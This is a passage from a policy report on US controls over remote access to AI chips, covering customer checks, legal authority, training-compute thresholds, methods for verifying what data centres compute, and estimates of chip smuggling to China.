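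The table doesn't fit every chip. Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and its TPP reflects the 8-bit speed. A group of 86 Rubin GPUs would need about 840 days for 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, but 192 days at 8 bits. The limit is therefore strictest for customers who use a new chip with the older 16-bit format.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is impractical at the limit because the model would be obsolete long before it was finished. A run of 10²⁵ is slow but possible. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A customer with 758 H800s could repeat that run in about five months.

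Smaller jobs face almost no obstacle. A company could fine-tune existing models, test ideas for a larger run elsewhere, generate training text or offer a chatbot. By the earlier calculation for a 70-billion-parameter model, 758 H100s could in theory work on more than 200,000 replies at once. The real number would be far lower, because storing the model leaves little memory on each chip for the conversations.

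The limit applies to computing speed, not to the total computation over a year. Renting 1,500 H100s for six months provides about as much computation as renting 750 for twelve, but only the first exceeds the limit. A regulator could instead cap total chip-hours. That would stop customers from compensating for a slower cluster by using it for longer, but every provider would have to keep a running total for each customer and share it with the other providers.

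A customer can also split its business among unconnected providers. Five data centres with 700 H100s each provide 3,500 in total, and none exceeds the limit. This works well for inference or many small experiments, which don't need a link between the sites. The customer would have to connect the sites to train one large model across all five. Training would then be slower than at a single site, and the data centres might count as legally "linked". But the providers might not know about each other, so BIS would have to combine their records to notice the split.

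### Checking customers, and their customers

A data centre operator can count its chips but can't tell from the hardware who benefits from them. The rule therefore relies on know-your-customer checks, which banks already use against money laundering.

National Law Review describes these checks as having two layers. Before shipping, a chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, and be able to pass that information to BIS. The screening must look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

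That presumption gives sellers a strong reason to ask, because without it they could protect themselves by staying ignorant. It may also prevent an honest data centre with poor records from buying chips.

Existing contracts make it harder for data centre operators to identify who uses their chips. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that current agreements to buy capacity may not entitle an operator to find out about its customers' customers. A company that rents 500 GPUs and resells them by the hour might have hundreds of users and regard their names as a trade secret.

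The cost of investigating a large customer looks modest beside the size of its contract. Renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $37 million at the hourly price of $5.60 per chip that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024. But if BIS adds customers together, a hundred Chinese start-ups with eight H100s each would also exceed the limit, so providers would have to check small customers too.

These checks find careless evaders more easily than careful ones. Company records show when a subsidiary has a Chinese parent, but they may not show that a new firm with a local director and local shareholders has a private agreement to work for someone in China. Providers can look for other signs, such as payments from an unrelated company or a young firm with no products that wants hundreds of GPUs, but none of these is proof.

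BIS had already used customer checks in a narrower case. Its January 2026 policy made these checks a condition for approving H200 sales to China, to prevent unauthorised remote access to the exported chips.

The new rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review points out that chips installed there have never been exported, so the rule doesn't by its terms restrict a Chinese company that rents them. This gap is less dangerous than a similar one abroad, because American cloud companies would keep better records and have to obey a US court order. It is still odd that 758 H100s would need a licence in Osaka but not in Ohio.

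### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use the computing power. BIS says these countries present a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

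Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A US cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The reports should also help BIS start an inventory of American-owned chips in these countries.

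Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. BIS doesn't name the UAE among the five new countries, probably because the rule restores older licence requirements for three existing groups of countries, and the UAE belongs to one of them.

BIS has also threatened countries whose governments tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from those countries, tighten their status under US export controls or put individual companies on the Entity List, which bars those companies from receiving many US products without a licence.

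The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which was much broader. The Biden administration had published the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners, and capped how much computing power many other countries could receive. A single buyer could still import up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence.

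The 12 million limit is less than half that figure, but the two measure different things. The old allowance capped the chips delivered to a buyer each year, so a buyer could build a larger cluster over several years. The new limit caps what restricted companies can use at one time, but the data centre can be any size.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also removed its approval scheme for individual data centres. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created the scheme in October 2024 to let trusted sites receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Diffusion Rule later divided the scheme into worldwide and national versions. Companies with worldwide approval had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. Unlike the November rule, which mainly controls who uses computing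 power, a limit of this kind controls where it accumulates.

### Electricity and the view from above

Large AI data centres, such as the 1,037 MW New Carlisle site, are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a private research group, identifies them from satellite images, permits and company statements, and can estimate their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It has therefore tracked a large share of frontier data centres without any legal power to inspect them.

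A cluster at the November limit is much harder to find. Sastry and colleagues' figures put the power draw of 758 H100s and their servers at about 1 MW, roughly a thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity. At NVIDIA's planning ratio, 86 Rubin GPUs need about 0.2 MW. Either cluster would fit in a small part of an ordinary commercial data centre. Satellites can help to enforce rules on the largest training sites, but enforcing the US limit on renting depends almost entirely on records.

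A government can learn of a planned data centre earlier from grid connection applications than from satellite images. A developer has to apply to the electricity network years before a large site opens and state how much power it wants and where. The authority that approves the connection can refuse it or impose conditions, such as a report on the chips in the data centre.

In practice, electricity regulators have priorities other than regulating AI. The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted connection rules for data centres in September 2026. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers longer to meet deadlines for drawing power. These rules concern access to the electricity network rather than AI. A state that made them much stricter might lose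 investment to its neighbours.

An operator can also generate its own electricity. Colossus 1 in Memphis ran partly on gas turbines while its grid connection was incomplete. Generating power on site avoids the grid regulator but doesn't hide the site, because turbines need fuel, usually require an air-pollution permit, and show up in satellite images.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Regulators could check the two figures against each other. For example, 10,000 H100s and their servers draw about 12.5 MW at full load. If a data centre that declares this many chips uses 25 MW, it may contain undeclared machines. If it uses 2 MW for months, the chips may be idle or may have left the country.

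This comparison would reveal only large discrepancies, because consumption varies with demand. The loss of 758 chips out of 10,000 would be easy to miss, so a government could combine the disclosures with location checks or a visit. Malaysia also has a commercial reason to act, because better oversight could help its companies obtain US licences.

### Legal authority and foreign objections

The rule regulates what a foreign company does in its own country, with equipment it already owns, for a customer its government may allow it to serve. The United States claims this power because the chips contain or depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that an operator can't avoid the rule by putting US-origin chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for small amounts of US content doesn't apply when the operator knows of a prohibited use.

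Supporters can reply that no data centre has to buy American chips, and that conditions on resale and use are a normal part of export control. In practice, compliance with the rule also depends more on future sales than on foreign courts. Most operators will comply as long as they want NVIDIA's next product, but that leverage would weaken if a competitive supplier appeared outside US control.

The legal authority is less certain within the United States. The main export-control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations didn't cover the sale of computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such sales, which suggests that it once thought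 it needed new legislation.

BIS's best reply is that the rule still controls chips rather than services. Export regulations have long treated a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, so a data centre that starts serving a restricted company is transferring the chips to a new use. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments, where the supplier needs a licence before anything leaves the factory, but weaker for machines that stay where they were installed years earlier and only gain another customer.

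BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. An October 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review explains that BIS now interprets that phrase to include computing power, and tests whether restricted companies account for 50 percent of a data centre's use. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Those claims are hard to reconcile with the previous advice, and a company that relied on that advice could now face an investigation.

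The administration may not have been united. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS still has to decide the licence applications, and case-by-case review leaves it free to be strict or lenient.

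The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the legal question. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would expand BIS's authority to include remote access by foreign persons, through the internet or a cloud service, to items under US export controls. Chips inside the United States are subject to those controls too, so BIS might be able to use the Act to cover American data centres.

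The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it was still a proposal when the November rule came out. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, about six weeks before the 90-day period for existing data centres runs out. If the bill isn't law by the time Congress ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

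## Finding out what a data centre is computing

A regulator can count the chips in a data centre and find out who rents them without learning whether they are training a model, answering users' requests or forecasting the weather. The US exemption for recommender systems depends on what the chips are computing, as do several laws on AI developers, which apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of operations.

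### Laws with a training threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. All three laws rely on the developer's own operation count.

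A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the EU figure to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The Act lets the Commission change the number but contains no formula for doing so.

### Calculating the size of a training run

An outsider can estimate the size of a run by rearranging the formula for training time:

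operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Suppose a developer uses 4,000 H100s for 60 days. With 16-bit numbers, the chips perform 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 40 percent utilisation, which is below the EU threshold, and 1.03 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent, which is above it. An inspector who knows only the number of chips, the time and the electricity connection can't tell whether the law applies, because these are the same in both cases.

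The developer can also calculate the total from the model, at about 6 operations per parameter per training token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the two methods give very different answers, either the declared utilisation is wrong or the chips also did something else.

The methods can also give different totals when the developer has done nothing wrong, because training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole first pass through the model raises the work from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, which would take this run from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.09 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold therefore needs a rule on whether repeated operations count.

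Even an exact figure for the computation used in the original training run leaves out other work that affects what a model can do. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer does later, but other people can continue training a published model without the developer's knowledge. Computation used for inference doesn't count towards the size of a training run, although a reasoning model can improve its answers by using more of it.

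Distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one, causes a larger gap. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of this output takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations, or about one two-hundredth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the large model has a trillion parameters, generating those tokens takes another 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Including them makes the total about 40 times larger, but still below the threshold. Neither figure includes the training of the large model. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to decide which developers to examine first, but a poor measure of a particular model's capability.

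### Six verification layers

The most detailed plan for checking what AI chips do comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It had not gone through formal peer review. The plan covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and it begins with a declaration in which the operator states what its chips did. A verifier then has to answer four questions:

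- Did the declared work happen as described?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the known data centres do anything else?
- Does the operator have other data centres that it didn't declare?

An operator that wants to break the rules will cheat on the question with the weakest check. If three checks would each catch a violation 95 percent of the time and the fourth only 20 percent, the operator's chance of being caught is 20 percent.

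Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, meaning separate sets of checks, not levels of a computer. In principle, each layer could answer all four questions on its own.

| Verification layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Current chips probably too easy to hack, and may need replacing |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | Needs research, and redesigned hardware for full coverage |
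| Analog sensors | Meters record power and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat some of the work | Can be added to existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to use, with uncertain results |
| Staff interviews | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Largely ready, with uncertain results |
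| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Already in use, with uncertain results |

The three technical layers would give more detailed evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around them until research has advanced a good deal. The three layers that depend on people need much less preparation. A government that needed to verify something in 2027 would have to rely mostly on people and on the operator's own records.

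### The operator's records

To bill customers, cloud companies already record which chips each one uses, for how long and with what network connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. They wouldn't have to look at the customer's code or data.

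Billing records are most useful for ruling customers out. An H100 running 8-bit calculations at peak speed needs 1.4 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold. A customer who has used fewer H100-hours than that can't have reached the threshold on those machines, whatever it was computing. This would clear nearly all customers and leave a small group for closer checks.

The records can't rule out that a customer has split a job among several providers. They are also weak evidence when a developer owns its data centre, because the company under investigation writes the records.

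### Measuring power and activity

Training and inference use electricity differently. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months. Its power draw resembles a steady industrial load over hours, but it can fall almost to idle and recover within seconds. Power draw during inference varies more randomly because it depends on when users send requests.

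Early work on telling workloads apart assumed an honest operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a method that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using data on power, network use and chip activity. In April 2026 it noted that nobody had systematically tested such methods against people who disguise their work. Several researchers have since done so.

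Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, to detect AI training. They recorded these readings once per second in 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, but it mistook about 3 percent of other runs for training. At that rate, a regulator who checked 10,000 chips that weren't training would get about 300 false alarms.

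They then tried 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. To test the program on unfamiliar disguises, they trained it on 19 kinds and tested it on the remaining one. It still averaged 92 percent accuracy, but fell below 90 percent on five kinds and to 43 percent on the hardest.

These results assume that nobody can falsify the readings, which is reasonable when a cloud company checks a customer but not when a government checks the cloud company. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* explores measurements that would work even if neither the chip nor its server could be trusted, but these measurements provide only statistical signs of activity.

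Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by clamping their own current probe around the power cables of an H200. Their 97 percent accuracy came from five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that inference doesn't have. Power drops because memory speed limits this step, leaving the arithmetic units less busy.

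An operator can make the power drop harder to find by updating only a small set of added parameters, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and running a lot of inference between updates. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested this disguise, a detection program trained only on other disguises caught between 48 and 88 percent of cases. A second test, specifically for the power drop, raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

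Both experiments relied on examples of forbidden work, but an operator may run forbidden work that isn't among them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used recordings of only the permitted work on an H200, which was inference and idle time. A program flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 periods of training that Kimpson hid among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

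One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms together. Kimpson also used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, on a single chip.

A more serious weakness is that the verifier has to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level completely hid one kind of disguised training. The monitor still appeared to work well, because it raised no false alarms and detected ordinary, undisguised training in a test. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips ran during the recording, which requires much of the trust the method is meant to replace.

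Putting a probe on every chip would also mean installing thousands of devices at each site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether one meter for a whole building is enough. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange corrections, so the building's power rises and falls about once per second. This rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, and the method tracks the drift. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without a large run. The meter needed to take only two readings per second.

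Only one of eight disguises defeated the monitoring, which was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. This hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small training experiments, the irregular steps also increased the computation needed to get an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent.

These figures come from simulated power data, because the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre. The simulated run also took 90 percent of the site's computing power, so the result is weak evidence about whether power meters could detect a small run hidden in a large building. Other machines with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. The study still makes power meters look more useful than they did in early 2026, at least for finding the very large runs that the laws cover.

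### Network traffic

A network tap copies some of the data that passes between machines. During training, the copied data should match the size of the declared model and the timing of its steps. A tap between server racks could work with existing equipment, but much of the hardware that links chips inside a server is proprietary or shares a package with the AI chip. Baker and colleagues conclude that manufacturers would have to redesign this hardware before a tap could copy all the data.

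The verifier must also be able to read the data. If the operator encrypts the links to protect its model from thieves and doesn't share the key, the verifier can learn only the amount and timing of the traffic from the tap. How to prove from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work is still an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

### Repeating part of the work

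Power measurements can show that chips are training, but not which model they are training or on what data. An inspector can check the model and data by repeating part of the calculation.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed a complete system based on this idea. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run that produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips secretly. Inspectors would visit a sample of chips, read the fingerprints and ask the developer for a training record that explained each one.

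The check of a training record has four steps:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals during training. It also keeps the data and code it used between checkpoints.
2. The verifier chooses some of the intervals at random.
3. For each one, a trusted computer starts from the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to the later one.
4. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer saved.

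Checking a random sample of intervals takes much less computation than repeating them all. If a developer has faked 50 of the 1,000 intervals in a record, repeating 60 chosen at random, or 6 percent of the work, gives about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

Verifiers are much less likely to catch a developer who joins parts of two genuine training runs and presents them as one. Only the interval at the join is false, and a check of 60 intervals has a 6 percent chance of including it. Verifiers therefore need tests that take little enough compute to run on every interval, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

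A developer could also cheat with the code, for example by writing a supposed training program that copies finished weights hidden in the data. The program would produce the same false result every time the verifier ran it. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only programs with the standard structure of a training step, in which each change to the weights follows from the model's errors on the data.

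Even a run that was reported honestly may not give exactly the same results when repeated. Computers round non-integer numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and those differences can grow over many steps. The verifier has to control the order or allow a margin of error. Baker and colleagues think inference can be made repeatable with little overhead. In the few training experiments available, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

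Since 2023 researchers have built only parts of Shavit's system. Programmers have released a limited open-source tool that produces signed certificates of how a model was trained. Baker and colleagues describe experiments with two defences against fake records. One requires the developer to train on the data in a random order it can't choose. The other tests whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data especially well, as genuine checkpoints do. The first defence doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. This gap is significant because developers now rely on reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

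### Adding up the chip-hours

Repeating declared work doesn't reveal work that the operator left out. For that, the verifier can compare the hours that the chips were running with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose meters show that 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares one training run of 10²⁵ operations. If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation, the declared run accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours. The other 1.6 million would be enough for a secret run of about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the verifier assumes 40 percent instead, the declared run accounts for 7.0 million chip-hours, leaving almost none unaccounted for.

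The verifier needs a good estimate of the utilisation a competent operator would achieve. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the hardware and the type of work, and that about 50 percent is common in AI training. Assuming a high figure makes it harder to hide work but casts suspicion on honest operators with inefficient software. They suggest that verifiers could help those operators improve their programs, perhaps with compensation.

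Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips use. This is also imprecise, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the temperature and how much data the chip moves. Both methods suit rules that can tolerate some undeclared work. They can't rule out a job small enough to fall within the margin of error, such as fine-tuning an existing model.

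### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

The technical checks are reliable only if inspectors confirm that no power cable bypasses the meter, no hidden room contains more machines and nobody has opened the sensors. Baker and colleagues also suggest visits during construction, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency makes to nuclear sites, and security cameras that reveal tampering.

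Employees may know things that no sensor can measure. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 credited by Google for Gemini. If 100 people know about a violation and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance falls to 18 percent. A government that picks a few loyal staff and watches them closely could reduce the chance much further.

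The operator could be required to send many employees to regular private meetings at the verifier's office, so that a visit wouldn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. The verifier could show each person part of the operator's declaration and ask whether it was accurate. An engineer who didn't know that the operator was breaking a rule might still notice that the declared number of chips was wrong.

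Interviews work in a similar way, but they can also expose people who intend to keep the secret, because a group has to keep its lies consistent. Intelligence agencies don't need the operator's cooperation, though other countries may find it hard to confirm the agencies' findings. All three methods will become weaker if AI systems take over more of the engineering work and fewer people need to know about each project.

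### Protecting trade secrets

The records that make verification reliable are also the ones a competitor would most like to steal. A verifier needs the weights, the data and the code to repeat a training run, and needs users' requests, which may be private, to repeat a sample of inference. Disclosing only the total number of chip-hours reveals much less, but it also lets the verifier confirm much less about what the data centre computed.

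Power measurements are safer, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights. Slower sensors would reduce this risk. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, keeping only one measurement in 256 hardly affected the results, so a verifier may not need the most revealing data.

For more detailed checks, the main proposal is to have a computer examine the secrets without showing them to a person. Confidential computing can do this by running an agreed program on encrypted data and releasing only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, according to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that became known in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

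The alternative is a small "trusted cluster" in a building that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The operator brings in its records and controls everything that leaves, including staff, storage devices and messages. If no more than one megabyte could leave the building each day, copying out the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than 380 years. A short message could still reveal a valuable training method, so the two sides would need to agree on what a result may contain. The simplest result would be "compliant" or "not compliant".

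Such a limited answer makes it hard to resolve a dispute. If the result is "not compliant", an honest operator will want to know why, and the verifier may need more information to investigate. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification and moving to more intrusive checks only if doubts remain. They also say an AI system could investigate inside the cluster, since operators could erase its memory afterwards. The system would have to be reliable enough for both sides to accept its conclusions.

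## Measuring how much gets past the restrictions

Checks on declared data centres can't reveal undeclared chips, so a government judging a hardware limit also has to estimate how much computing power the restricted users obtain despite it. The limit has an effect only if they end up with less than they would have without it. Nearly all the evidence on this concerns China.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

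*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, provides the main estimate for 2024: about 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China. The figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer calculates the total thousands of times, each time picking a plausible value for each unknown, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. Ninety percent of the results fell between about 17,000 and 770,000 chips. At the median, smuggled chips provided 10 percent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

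Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 using two methods. On the export side, it adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling gives a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 using its own simulation.

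| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | Uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | None | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100 equivalents, total to end of 2025 | None | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90 percent range for the total | None | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians are fairly close, but the three estimates aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of Chinese sellers and the size of their sales.

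The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and bases its central value of 25 percent on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the H100 equivalents in the known cases reached China, the total smuggled there would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 800,000 at 25 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

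In a later, higher estimate, the research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis didn't publish a number of chips. Tom's Hardware converted the power into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by counting only the chips' own power. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the servers, at about 1.25 kilowatts for each H100-class chip, it equals 1.2 million chips, which is within Epoch AI's range. The conversion matters because 1.5 million B200s would exceed ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total AI computing power from all sources.

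NVIDIA calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a company spokesperson says the diversion in recent court cases amounts to less than half of one percent. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. The two figures are compatible, because court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found and charged.

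Public records document much less. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS considers these a small part of the total because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

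Customs data suggest much larger flows. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 H100 equivalents at the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases. This is supporting evidence rather than a count of smuggled chips, because the two countries may classify the same goods differently or disagree about where a shipment began.

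### The 2026 prosecutions

The US Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*. In the largest, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people on 19 March 2026.

Press reports often cite a figure of $2.5 billion for this case. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* explains that an intermediary company spent this amount on servers in 2024 and 2025. The specific shipments to China that prosecutors describe were worth at least $510 million and took place within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the company's servers ended up in China, so Epoch AI's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. At the upper figure, this case would account for half of the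 computing power in Epoch AI's list.

The other cases are smaller:

- BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes a second federal case in March 2026, involving $170 million.
- On 1 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million that it alleges he helped send to China in 2023 and 2024.
- In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips, of which 74 allegedly reached China. With the usual eight chips in each, that would be 592 chips.

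These are allegations, and in late November the Super Micro and Taiwanese cases were still before the courts.

Prosecutions are a slow measure of smuggling. Lui's arrest came about two years after the last alleged shipments, so cases about chips smuggled in 2026 may not appear until 2028. The number of cases also depends on how many investigators the government employs, so a larger enforcement budget could raise it even while smuggling fell. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million from three reported deals, more than twice the $55 million that BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year.

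### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, could change the estimates more than any other open case. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs by November 2025, at a cost of at least $4.6 billion. NVIDIA's inspection found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference of 50,000 chips, mostly of the Blackwell generation, is equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

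Diversion could explain the missing chips, but some may have been in storage or in transit, or the two counts may have covered different sites and dates. Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips went to China. Tom's Hardware relays a press claim that about 240,000 GPUs were diverted, which is hard to reconcile with the import records, since Bloomberg found only 136,000.

US authorities opened their investigation in 2024. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026 and will normally refuse them licences. It based the listing on a risk of diversion, not a finding of guilt.

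Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. The companies the US blacklisted include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Alibaba calls Apex's listing "erroneous" and denies that Apex ever diverted chips. Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit, but the country's trade minister said in November that the government had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants.

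### Why Singapore's sales figures mislead

Singapore accounted for 22 percent of NVIDIA's revenue but only 1 percent of its chips are in use there, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The 21-point gap is not necessarily the share of chips that has gone missing.

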